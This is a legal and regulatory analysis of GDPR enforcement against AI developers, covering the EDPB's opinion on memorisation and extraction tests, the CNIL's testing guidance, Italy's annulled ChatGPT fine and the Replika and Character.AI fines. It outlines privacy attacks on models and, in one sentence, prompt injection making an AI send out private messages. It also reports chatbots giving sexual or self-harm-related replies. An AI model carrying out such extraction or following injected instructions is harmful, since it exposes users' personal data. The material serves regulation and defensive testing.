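These difficulties raise the question of whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR applies to storing and using it, and a company that downloads it takes on duties of its own, whereas an anonymous model falls outside the GDPR. The national authorities had no common position on this question, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for one. The EDPB adopted its answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), on 17 December 2024.

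Some models can never qualify. If a developer trains a model on recordings of a person so that it can imitate their voice, the model necessarily involves that person's data. For models built for other purposes, the EDPB set two conditions, and a model must meet both:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
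2. The likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both apply "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data went into training. An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. It must also consider people who are not meant to have access. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one open to the public.

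The EDPB listed examples of the tests that an authority may take into account. In outline, they ask the following questions.

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this person's record in the training data? |
| Attribute inference | What is the missing detail about a person of whom the tester already knows something? |
| Regurgitation | Does the model output passages from its training data? |
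| Model inversion | Can someone work backwards from the model's outputs to features of the training data, such as a face? |
| Reconstruction | Can someone rebuild whole training records? |
| Exfiltration | Can someone get stored data out of the model by other means? |

Membership inference reveals only that a record was in a model's training data, but that fact can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, a person's presence in the dataset reveals their diagnosis.

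Authorities should look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests. Passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. The EDPB also expects the developer to document its work, and would ideally find in the file:

- any impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding that none was necessary;
- the advice of the company's data protection officer;
- the measures taken during design and later, and the threats that they addressed;
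- the ratio of training data to parameters, and estimates of how likely it is that someone could identify a person;
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, with the results;
- what the developer told the companies that use the model about the remaining risks.

An authority can act on this without extracting anybody's address from the model. If it cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has breached the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR. That breach carries a higher maximum fine than a breach of Article 32.

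### Whether a developer could pass

Developers have tools for these tests. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Meta that runs membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks on a model and uses the results to estimate how well the model protects privacy in practice. A developer could include these results in the file that the EDPB wants to see.

Good test results might still not be enough, because the EDPB's standard protects every individual. Suppose a developer trains a model on messages from 600,000 people, as ScatterLab did, then attacks it once for each of 10,000 people chosen at random and extracts nothing. By a common statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, which would be 180 people across all 600,000. An average also does not show the risk to people with unusual records,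 which is the greatest. A developer therefore needs to show that it designed the model to prevent memorisation, and use the tests to check that the design worked.

A narrow model trained with differential privacy on data without names might pass, but a general chatbot probably would not. Ruschemeier observes that popular language models still produce identifying information, whether by design or by accident. The EDPB's opinion also makes no exception for well-known facts. If a model can give a politician's place of birth because its training data included a biography, its output relates to a person in that data. To pass, developers would have to remove knowledge that users want the model to have.

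The developer of a general chatbot would do better to accept that the GDPR applies. The developer must then have a legal basis for the processing, inform people, respect their rights and secure the model, but the model is not unlawful just because the GDPR applies. The EDPB also expects a company that uses somebody else's model to assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully, in more detail when the risk is higher.

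### The French method

The French authority has gone furthest in turning the opinion into instructions. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), dated 5 January, the CNIL tells developers to analyse any model they train on personal data. They should first look for signs of memorisation, such as identifying details, duplicates, rare records or a large number of parameters, though the absence of these signs does not prove that the model is safe. In most cases they will then have to test the model by attacking it.

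One of the guide's examples is a neural network that recognises domestic appliances from households' energy consumption. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the network's predictions may be noticeably more confident for those households than for others that own one. An outsider could use the difference to work out which homes the developer had collected data from. The CNIL would require an attack test even though the network does not generate text.

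The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving to harder ones. In another example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple questions extract some of the public text. The hospital can stop testing there if it assumes that simple questions would also extract the medical reports and protects the model accordingly. Otherwise, it can keep testing to find out how exposed the reports are.

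A developer can also build safeguards around a model that is itself subject to the GDPR, for example by filtering its outputs and preventing users from accessing it directly. If these work well enough, use of the whole system may fall outside the GDPR. The developer must always test such a system, and the CNIL warns that contracts restricting access are no substitute for technical protection.

In the guide, the CNIL recommends that developers regularly check, as part of their security obligations, whether their analysis still holds as extraction techniques improve. If someone extracts personal data, the developer must consider whether this is a breach that it has to report, and the CNIL may require it to retrain or remove the model. But the CNIL says that the developer may not be liable if it tested and documented the model properly and an unforeseeable advance then made the extraction possible.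 This follows the Court of Justice's approach in the Bulgarian case, where a successful attack did not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate.

Small companies may struggle to run the tests, because researchers mostly write attack software for experiments and there is no standard way to code the tests. In June 2025 the CNIL announced a project to address this, *PANAME* (2025), with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital platform experts at PEReN and a public research programme on privacy. The partners planned to produce a shared library of tests, at least partly open source, within 18 months. In early 2026 they asked companies, laboratories and public bodies to try it without pay, and they planned to publish it in autumn 2026.

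An extraction test can itself count as processing personal data, because a successful test gives the tester somebody's personal details. Testers must therefore have a legal ground, work in a secure environment, limit access and make no decisions about individuals based on the results.

The CNIL also maintains Genmod, a tool that traces which open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) descend from which others. The CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a faster version in August. If a test finds personal data in a model, Genmod could show which later models may have inherited it, though it does not test models itself.

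### One behaviour among many

On memorisation, data protection law comes close to requiring what AI safety researchers call red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what it will do. The Garante had ordered Foodinho and Deliveroo to check their algorithms' results, but those orders applied only to the two companies and did not specify a method. The EDPB and the CNIL address every developer that trains on personal data in the EU, name the kinds of attack to test, and expect the tests to keep up with new techniques. Ruschemeier and others hold that the authorities already regulate AI, which is a fair description where memorisation is concerned.

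Developers may reply that they cannot tell when they have done enough. *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform* criticises the opinion for listing many things to try without guaranteeing that any authority will accept the result. The paper favours "safe harbours", public commitments not to penalise companies that meet clear conditions. The criticism is justified, because neither the EDPB nor the CNIL puts a number on "insignificant". The CNIL's statement about unforeseeable attacks gives developers some reassurance, but it comes from only one national authority and is not a firm promise.

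The duty to test is also limited, because the full set of attacks is necessary mainly for a developer that claims its model is anonymous. Like the hospital in the CNIL's example, a developer can stop testing early if it assumes that its model contains personal data and accepts that the GDPR applies. It must then secure the model under Article 32, which calls for regular testing of safeguards but does not specify which attacks to test against.

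The larger objection is that all these tests look for one kind of behaviour. Complaints about Lee Luda's racist, homophobic and ableist language set off the press coverage that led the Commission to investigate, yet none of the eight violations concerned that language. A chatbot that had passed every test on the EDPB's list could have made the same remarks. The tests would not detect false accusations or dangerous medical advice either. They would also miss prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or a web page cause an AI system to send out private messages it can read at that moment, because the attack does not depend on anything the model has memorised.

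Authorities could test other behaviour the same way, with attacks of increasing difficulty, repeated as techniques improve, and a record of who ran them and what they found. The tests are legally confined to memorisation because the EDPB and the CNIL require them in order to determine whether a model contains personal data. Once a developer has shown that it does not, the GDPR stops applying to the model, though it still covers the personal data that users type into it.

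## The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 and the fine that was annulled

What people type into a chatbot is often personal data, whether or not the model behind it contains any. On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some users of ChatGPT the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' billing details. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had released the chatbot less than four months earlier and had no establishment in the EU. Italy investigated and fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026 without considering whether the company had broken the law.

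### A reply sent to the wrong user

The fullest official account of the bug is in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), usually called Decision 755. ChatGPT's servers handle many conversations at once and sort messages and replies into queues, so that each user receives the right replies in the right order. Errors in a few lines of code caused the system to copy some of this traffic into other users' queues.

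The fault lasted from 1:00 to 10:00 a.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI learned of it at 7:50, when a user reported something odd. No outside attacker was involved. The company traced the fault to a previously unknown bug in an open-source library, which is ready-made code that anyone can use, and repaired it the same day.

The billing details belonged to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Other users could have seen their names, email addresses, card types, the last four digits of their cards and the expiry dates. OpenAI said this applied to 1.2% of the subscribers active during those nine hours. It contacted everyone potentially affected, including 440 people in Italy.

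Unlike Lee Luda, ChatGPT did not disclose these details in the text it generated. The model generated its replies as usual, but the software around it delivered some of them to the wrong person. An online shop could have the same fault, so this was an ordinary failure of confidentiality, which the security duty in Article 32 covers.

### Italy's order and its nine conditions

The Garante learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The bug had prompted the investigation, but the order rested on four other problems: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

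On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions:

1. publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used their data for training;
2. give non-users, too, a tool to object to that use;
3. give people a tool to have inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers corrected or, if that was technically impossible, to have their data erased;
4. show the notice to new users before they registered, and to existing users when they next logged in;
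5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on their consent or its own legitimate interests instead;
6. give users a tool to object to training on their data, if it relied on legitimate interests;
7. ask every user in Italy for their age and exclude minors on the basis of the answer;
8. submit a plan for real age verification and carry it out by the end of September;
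9. run an information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante.

None of the conditions dealt with the bug or with security, and only the third directly concerned the content of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. On the third condition, however, OpenAI said it was still researching how to make corrections. In the meantime, people could write to a dedicated email address or fill in a form.

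The age check was also weak at first. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm they had a parent's consent, but a child could lie about both. In September 2023 OpenAI hired Yoti, an outside company, to verify ages in Italy. Users could scan an identity document, use a credit card, or take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimated their age. OpenAI reported an error of 1.79 years for the selfie method, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old.

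For the campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper, bought space in two, published a web page and proposed a video. The Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. It also thought the plans were unlikely to reach the public. It later fined OpenAI far more over the campaign than over the bug.

### The charges and the fine

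The Garante sent OpenAI its formal charges on 26 January 2024 and adopted Decision 755 on 2 November. Apart from the dispute over the campaign, the decision covered OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, the day of the urgent order.

| GDPR articles | Charge | Outcome | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Failing to notify the Garante of the bug | Upheld | €320,000 |
| 5(2) and 6 | Failing to show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began | Upheld | Part of €9 million |
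| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Inadequate information for users, and none for non-users | Upheld | Part of €9 million |
| 24 and 25(1) | No system for checking users' ages | Upheld | Part of €9 million |
| 83(5)(e) | Disobeying the order to run an agreed campaign | Upheld | €5.68 million |
| 8 | Failing to obtain valid consent for children | Dropped | None |
| 5(1)(d) | Inaccurate answers about people | Sent to Ireland | None |

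The bug therefore accounted for about 2% of the fine. In the formal order at the end of Decision 755, the Garante listed Article 32 among the infringements and left out Article 33. This is probably a mistake, because the Garante had neither alleged a breach of Article 32 nor found one.

The charge on legal basis concerned timing and proof. OpenAI said it relied on its legitimate interest in building AI, but it completed its first written assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered ChatGPT, which it had released as a research preview. The Garante replied that whether a company is offering a service depends on the company's actions, not on what users discover. ChatGPT had been free, online and open to people in the EU from the first day.

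The impact assessment also dated from 24 February, and then only as a draft, but the Garante did not charge Article 35.

OpenAI said it had been open about training since 2016 and pointed to some 170 posts, research papers and notices. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them. Non-users could not have expected OpenAI to train a model on what they had put online, and the Garante thought this might affect the whole population of Italy.

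OpenAI also cited *Deutsche Wohnen* to argue that the Garante had not shown the intent or negligence that a fine requires. The company had not foreseen that ChatGPT would become a major consumer service, and said it had improved its practices quickly once that happened. The Garante treated this as evidence of negligence, because a company must comply before it processes people's data, whether or not its product succeeds. It called the negligence serious, but credited OpenAI for the changes it had made since. The fine came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly US$1 billion.

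### Notifying Ireland instead of Italy

On 23 March 2023, within the 72 hours that Article 33 allows, OpenAI had reported the bug to Ireland's DPC rather than to the Garante. Its report included a breakdown by country of the people affected. OpenAI told the Garante that it had been setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time and had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the information on.

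The Garante rejected this defence because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU on the day of the bug, and so no lead authority. Its Irish subsidiary did not yet exist. OpenAI therefore had to notify the authority of every EU country where the bug had affected people.

OpenAI also rated the risk to those people as low. But a company must notify unless a risk is *unlikely*, and OpenAI had notified the Irish authority, so it could not easily argue that no authority needed to know. The Garante still classed the infringement as minor because it had affected few people and no especially sensitive data, and OpenAI had acted fast.

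The Garante did not explain why it left out Article 32. Under the CJEU's ruling in the Bulgarian case, OpenAI would have had to prove that its security was appropriate. The Garante could have asked how the company tested outside code before relying on it, or why no second check confirmed that a reply belonged to the user who received it. OpenAI added such checks after the incident, which shows that they were feasible, though not that OpenAI had been negligent to do without them.

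### South Korea looks at the same bug

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which had penalised the maker of Lee Luda two years earlier, did consider OpenAI's security. The bug had exposed the details of 687 users in South Korea. According to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, the bug was in an open-source cache, a temporary store that OpenAI used to speed up the service. After technical experts reviewed the incident, the Commission concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of it, and imposed no penalty for security.

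It did fine OpenAI 3.6 million won (about US$2,800) for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The Commission also recommended preventive security measures and announced further inspections, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI* (2023).

Both authorities penalised OpenAI for how it reported the bug, not for having it. The Korean reasoning is close to the "state of the art" test in Article 32. If nobody knew of a flaw in a component, a company can hardly be at fault for not repairing it. The argument is weaker if the company could have guarded against such flaws in general by checking the final result before sending it to a user.

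The Italian fine for the late or missing report was more than a hundred times the Korean one, although fewer people were affected in Italy. The GDPR's maximum fines rise with turnover, which allows for such a difference.

### Age checks and unsuitable answers

The charge under Articles 24 and 25(1) began with a concern about what ChatGPT might say to children. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18, but OpenAI checked neither. In its charges, the Garante argued that this exposed children to answers unsuited to their development and self-awareness.

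In its defence, OpenAI described measures that resemble an AI safety programme. It said it had removed erotic and illegal material from the training data, had experts probe its models for harmful outputs (red-teaming), trained the models to refuse certain requests, and built classifiers to detect content that broke its rules. It also argued that ChatGPT was not aimed at children and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification.

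The Garante summarised these measures but made no finding on them, and upheld the charge on a narrower ground in contract law. It could have decided whether the measures were appropriate for a child of 13 and what evidence would show that they worked, which would have applied the design duty directly to model behaviour.

OpenAI relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for providing ChatGPT. A controller that relies on a contract must be able to show that the contract is valid under national law, and OpenAI's own terms required minors to have a parent's permission. Because OpenAI did not check users' ages, it could not know whether a minor had that permission, so it could not show that it was processing minors' data lawfully. It had therefore failed to take the measures that Articles 24 and 25 require. The Garante added that the lack of a common European standard for verifying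 age did not excuse a company from trying.

The charge under Article 8 also failed, because that article protects children whose data a company processes on the basis of consent, and OpenAI had instead relied on a contract to provide the service.

The finding under Articles 24 and 25 would also have applied to a chatbot that gave children only suitable answers. It would not have required a company that verified ages properly to make its answers safer for the 13-year-olds it let in.

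### What became of the inaccurate answers

The Garante never decided the complaint about false information, which was the one most directly about model behaviour. It had raised the issue in the urgent order of March 2023, included it in the nine conditions and charged it under Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate.

OpenAI replied that no language model can be fully accurate and that it warned users of this in a pop-up. If someone reported an error about themselves, it tried to correct the model with further training. If that failed, it filtered the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. It also cited a study from November 2023 in which its models had the lowest rate of invented answers among the leading services.

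An EDPB task force had considered the same question in its report of May 2024. It accepted that the purpose of training ChatGPT was not necessarily to provide accurate information. But because users were likely to take the answers as accurate, it said OpenAI had to explain how unreliable they could be. Explaining this did not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. The task force did not say how accurate a chatbot had to be.

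On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment, which gave Ireland the lead. The Garante reasoned that it could still punish infringements that were over by that date, such as the missing notification, but that the DPC had to deal with any that were continuing. Since OpenAI was still working on accuracy, the Garante classed that infringement as continuing and sent the file to the DPC. It did the same with the question of whether legitimate interests can justify training a model on people's data.

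A developer that keeps updating its model can usually say that it is still working on a problem with the model's outputs. Under the Garante's approach, complaints about model behaviour would therefore tend to pass to the new lead authority, while the old one would keep cases about paperwork failures that were already complete on the day of the launch.

### The judgment of 18 March 2026

OpenAI challenged Decision 755 on ten grounds. The challenge automatically suspended the Garante's order for a new six-month information campaign. In March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no power to adopt it. The court did not decide the other nine grounds, which disputed each infringement, the size of the fine and the campaign.

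The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company opens its first EU establishment during an investigation. The judge therefore relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which she regarded as authoritative though not binding. Under that opinion, a company that creates a main establishment while a case is pending can benefit from the one-stop shop, and the case passes to the new lead authority. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but it should have handed the case over when the DPC recognised the Irish establishment twenty days later, and it instead adopted its own decision more than eight months after that recognition.

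The Garante defended its distinction between finished and continuing infringements by citing a passage in the opinion which states that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing ones. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also gave practical reasons for rejecting the distinction:

- The date of the final decision is a clear cut-off, whereas lawyers can disagree about whether an infringement is over.
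- A court would have to examine the substance of each infringement before it could settle which authority had power to decide the case.
- One case could end up divided between two authorities, as this one had.

She noted that other authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The exceptions that let a national authority act in a cross-border case, such as urgency or a purely local matter, did not apply.

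The rule is simple and spares a company from defending the same conduct in many countries, but it does not fit easily with the GDPR's definitions. A lead authority has its role only in "cross-border processing", which Article 4(23) defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. The judge quoted that definition without asking whether ChatGPT's launch met it. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no EU establishment whose activities could have included the launch. The Garante had weakened its case by describing the processing as cross-border on the ground that it could affect people in several countries.

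The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the judge showed why Italy lost its power but not how Ireland could have gained any over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If Ireland has no such power, no authority can punish the launch. Other companies could then escape pending fines by opening an EU office shortly before the first decision. They suggest that this is a question for the CJEU.

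They go too far when they write that the court erased the distinction without examining it, since the judge gave several reasons. Their central point, which is stronger, is that Ireland may still have power over the launch's effects on people in Ireland, just as Italy had for people in Italy, but that would leave out nearly everyone else in the EU.

### Whether Italy appealed, and what Ireland has done

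The Garante said on 19 March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. The reasons became available on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). It is unclear whether an appeal followed; the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the annulment.

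The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has had the accuracy file since the Garante's decision, and there appears to be no Irish decision on it or on any other aspect of the launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review published in September of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, groups its observations on AI technologies under six headings, including transparency, legal basis and children but not accuracy. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, concerns commitments from several unnamed companies about training on private messages and does not mention ChatGPT's launch.

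### Christakis's tally

The day after the judgment, Christakis reviewed the results of Europe's response to ChatGPT in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023, and the EDPB had set up its task force. Shortly after Italy's fine, an official from another country's authority had told him that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published soon, but it never was. By his count, the only final decision on the launch period, from November 2022 to March 2023, was Italy's, which had now been annulled.

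He suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several national cases, and the court's remark about other authorities' files supports this. He also points to a footnote in the task force's report that called for authorities to transfer pending cases about *continuing* infringements to the lead authority. The Garante had made the same distinction, so the footnote gives its reading some support, although the judge preferred a different one.

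The count still appears to be right. Christakis and Monga repeated it in June 2026, and there is no sign of a later decision on the launch from any EU authority. It covers only decisions under the GDPR, so it excludes South Korea's fine. The title of Christakis's article refers more broadly to "one fine" for generative AI, which was already inaccurate when he wrote it, because the Garante had fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2025.

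Counting only final decisions also misses what the authorities achieved without them. Within weeks of the urgent order of March 2023, OpenAI had published a notice about training, let people object to it and introduced an age check. OpenAI told the Garante that non-users had previously had no way to object. Christakis thinks OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. The judge annulled only Decision 755 and accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open its case, so the judgment did not affect the urgent order or its conditions.

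Christakis also credits the investigations with helping to push OpenAI and other AI companies to set up in Europe. OpenAI says it was already working on its Irish company before the bug. Recognition of that company ended the Garante's authority over the case.

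## Replika and Character.AI

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or a romantic partner, in conversations that can last for months. The Garante fined the makers of two of them, Replika in 2025 and Character.AI in 2026. In both cases it was concerned about generative AI's risks to children, and in Replika's case also about what the chatbot said to vulnerable adults. The GDPR has no rule on what a chatbot may say, so the Garante charged the companies with failing to check ages, inform users and assess risks.

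### The order against Replika

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017 and marketed it as a "virtual friend" that could improve people's emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users could set it up as a friend, a therapist, a romantic partner or a mentor.

Press reports led the Garante to look into Replika. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the similar order against ChatGPT, its president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block users who said they were minors. Its replies could be sexually explicit, and the Garante considered some of them clearly incompatible with the protection owed to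 children and other vulnerable people. The decision does not quote any of these replies or say how many the Garante examined.

Luka blocked access from Italy. It claimed that its app already had an age gate (a page that asks for a date of birth) before the order, but the Garante found that the app had no age check of any kind when the order was issued.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met six conditions:

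1. show users in Italy an updated privacy notice before they registered;
2. put an age gate on every registration page;
3. add a "cooling-off period", so that a child whom the gate had refused could not immediately try again with another date of birth;
4. give users an easy way to exercise their rights over their data;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that looked for signs of a user's age in their messages;
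6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies, so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

Only the sixth condition concerned the replies, and it relied on users to report bad ones after receiving them.

Luka did more to control Replika's replies than the Garante had asked. It said it had trained its models to avoid inappropriate content and built filters for words and patterns associated with self-harm, insults or murder. When a filter detected one, the model would, for example, change the subject or point the user to self-help resources. Luka also blocked sexual conversations for anyone who had joined after 1 February 2023. For Italy, it promised a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content, and argued that the payment card would serve as a further age check.

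These were measures to control the model's behaviour, much like those OpenAI described in its own case. The Garante recorded them in its decision but reported no test of whether the filters worked.

### How unsuitable replies became excess data

The Garante sent Luka its formal charges in February 2024, and Luka did not answer them. The charges concerned the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. The Garante alleged, among other things, that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, including the training of its model. It also alleged that Luka's privacy notice was only in English, did not say how long Luka kept data, and told under-13s not to use the service without saying that it was for adults only.

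The charge about children, which the Garante also upheld, took several steps:

- Luka said that Replika was only for adults.
- It did not check ages, so children could register, and it had not assessed this risk in advance.
- It therefore collected children's data, which it did not need for a service for adults. This breached the principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c).
- It had not built in measures to prevent this, which breached Articles 24 and 25(1).

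The unsuitable replies made it serious to let children in, but were not themselves the infringement. The Garante also pointed to cases of self-harm that foreign media had linked to the chatbot.

The Garante's argument about excess data works only because Luka had excluded children. If Luka had opened Replika to 15-year-olds, it would have needed their data to provide the service, and the Garante would have had to find another argument, even if the chatbot had sent them the same replies. Luka's exclusion of children is also why the Garante dropped its charge about children's consent.

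Age checks were already a familiar remedy for the Garante. It restricted TikTok's use of data in January 2021, after the death of a girl in Palermo, according to headlines in Garante Privacy's *Press Room*. By May, TikTok had removed more than 500,000 accounts of Italian children under 13. Age checks can therefore keep many children off a service, but they do not make the service itself safer.

### Testing the age checks

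The Garante also examined Replika as it was in April 2025, when Luka did have an age gate, and found three weaknesses:

- Users could change their date of birth in their profile after registering, and Luka did not check the new date. A child who had lied to get in could enter their real age and keep the account.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a browser's incognito mode. A child whom the gate had refused could register with another email address, even an invented one.
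- The language analysis reacted only when users stated unambiguously that they were under 18. Even then, the app simply asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

These tests were simple, but they were a fair way to judge the system because a teenager could easily have found the same gaps. The Garante ordered Luka to close the gaps and correct its privacy notice within 30 days, and to report back within 60.

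The Garante also tested the button for flagging inappropriate replies, the only control over replies that it reported testing, but could not tell what effect the button had. It welcomed the button anyway and ordered nothing further. The GDPR requires a controller to demonstrate that its measures work, so the Garante could have asked Luka to show that flagged replies stopped recurring.

Better language analysis would intrude on users' privacy, because software has to search everyone's conversations to spot children who do not announce their age, and people tell a simulated partner very private things. In a statement on age checks, the EDPB (2025) said that providers should consider the effect on all fundamental rights, not only on data protection. It put the child's best interests first, including protection from violence and access to information from varied sources. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza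 artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, reports that the EU is working on tools that would let people prove they are over 18 without giving their name or full date of birth. Such a tool would make registration more reliable without anyone analysing the chats.

### The fine and the appeal

*Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, a notice from Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), confirms that the fine was €5 million. The Garante omitted the amount and its reasons for setting it from the published decision, which notes that an appeal was pending. No ruling on the appeal appears to be public.

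As in OpenAI's case, one issue is whether the Garante was the right authority to act. Luka had told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, whose staff took part in decisions about its model. If so, the Dutch authority might have been the lead authority. But Luka gave no name, address or company registration for the establishment, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco, so the Garante went ahead. A court in Rome has since annulled OpenAI's fine because the case belonged to Ireland, which gives Luka a strong incentive to produce the missing evidence.

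In its press release on the fine, the Garante also announced that it had opened a new investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

### Character.AI and the user who told the truth

Character.AI, from the American company Character Technologies, lets people create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante opened its case on 7 November 2024 and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*.

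Unlike Replika, Character.AI admitted some minors. The company told the Garante that it asked users for their date of birth and that the system should have refused anyone under 16 in the European Economic Area. In April 2025 the Garante tested this with a prospective Italian user who gave their age as 15, and the system let them register. The system had failed to enforce its own age limit, a fault the company could have found by trying its own registration form. Mancino treats the result as evidence that children can easily get around a check that relies on their word, but the user in this test gave an age that should have been refused.

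The Garante ordered Character Technologies to make its age checks work properly, stop minors it had blocked from registering again, and make minors' profiles private by default. The company had 120 days to report on its measures, according to Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026). That period ended around the beginning of November 2026. Neither the company's report nor any appeal appears to be public.

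The order on private profiles reflects Article 25(2), which deals with default settings. Replika's breach was of Article 25(1), on building safeguards into the design. The rest of the two lists differ as well:

| Duty | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Article 6) | Not identified for each use of data | Not listed |
| Data minimisation (5(1)(c)) | Children's data collected for an adult service | Not listed |
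| Accountability (5(2)) | Not listed | Breached |
| Informing people (12 to 14) | Notice only in English and incomplete (12 and 13) | Inadequate notice (12, 13 and 14) |
| General duty to take measures (24) | Breached | Breached |
| Representative in the EU (27) | Not listed | Appointed late |
| Impact assessment (35) | Not listed | Written late |
| Fine | €5 million | €158,000 |

Article 27 requires most companies that offer services to people in the EU but have no establishment there to appoint a representative whom authorities and users can contact. The Garante had rejected the claim about the Netherlands and Luka had appointed nobody, so the Garante could perhaps have charged Luka under this article too. Luka's impact assessment was also undated and unsigned. The differences between the lists therefore partly reflect what the Garante chose to charge.

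### What an earlier impact assessment could have covered

Character Technologies wrote its impact assessment too late. According to Mancino, the Garante insisted that a company must assess risk as part of designing a service, before the public uses it.

For a service like Character.AI, the assessment would have had to explain what the company did with users' conversations and whether it needed to keep them, especially those of 16- and 17-year-olds. It would also have had to consider how a younger child might gain access, who could see a minor's profile, and what a child might confide to a character that seemed to be a friend. The company would have had to name a safeguard for each risk. Article 35 also requires a company to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people affected, who here would include teenagers and perhaps their parents.

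The assessment could also have covered the chatbot's replies. The GDPR addresses risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which under recital 75 can involve physical as well as financial harm, and the recital mentions children in particular. A chatbot composes its replies by processing the user's messages, so if a character encourages a distressed teenager to hurt themselves, the harm comes at least partly from that processing. A thorough assessment would therefore cover what the characters say about self-harm or sex, how the company has tested this, and what happens when a filter fails.

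The timing matters because a company can change a product more easily before launch. Character Technologies could have admitted only adults from the start, or offered minors a more limited product. According to Punto Informatico's *Character.AI non protegge i minori, una multa dal Garante*, the company eventually barred under-18s from chatting and introduced guided stories. That change affects what children can hear from a character far more than anything the Garante ordered.

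### Why the second fine was so much smaller

Luka's fine was about 32 times as large as Character Technologies'. Character Technologies' fine was half the €320,000 that the Garante had set for OpenAI's failure to notify it of the ChatGPT bug. Punto Informatico called the Character Technologies fine rather trivial for a company with such ambitions in AI.

The Garante's announcement did not explain the amount. Both companies breached duties in the upper tier of fines, so the legal maximum does not account for the difference between the fines. But the findings against Character Technologies were narrower. The Garante did not find that the company lacked a legal basis or had collected excess data, and neither point was in the original charges as Digital Policy Alert lists them. The company had also produced its assessment and appointed its representative, though late, and the Garante acknowledged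 the improvements it made during the investigation. Luka had made improvements too, but it never answered the formal charges.

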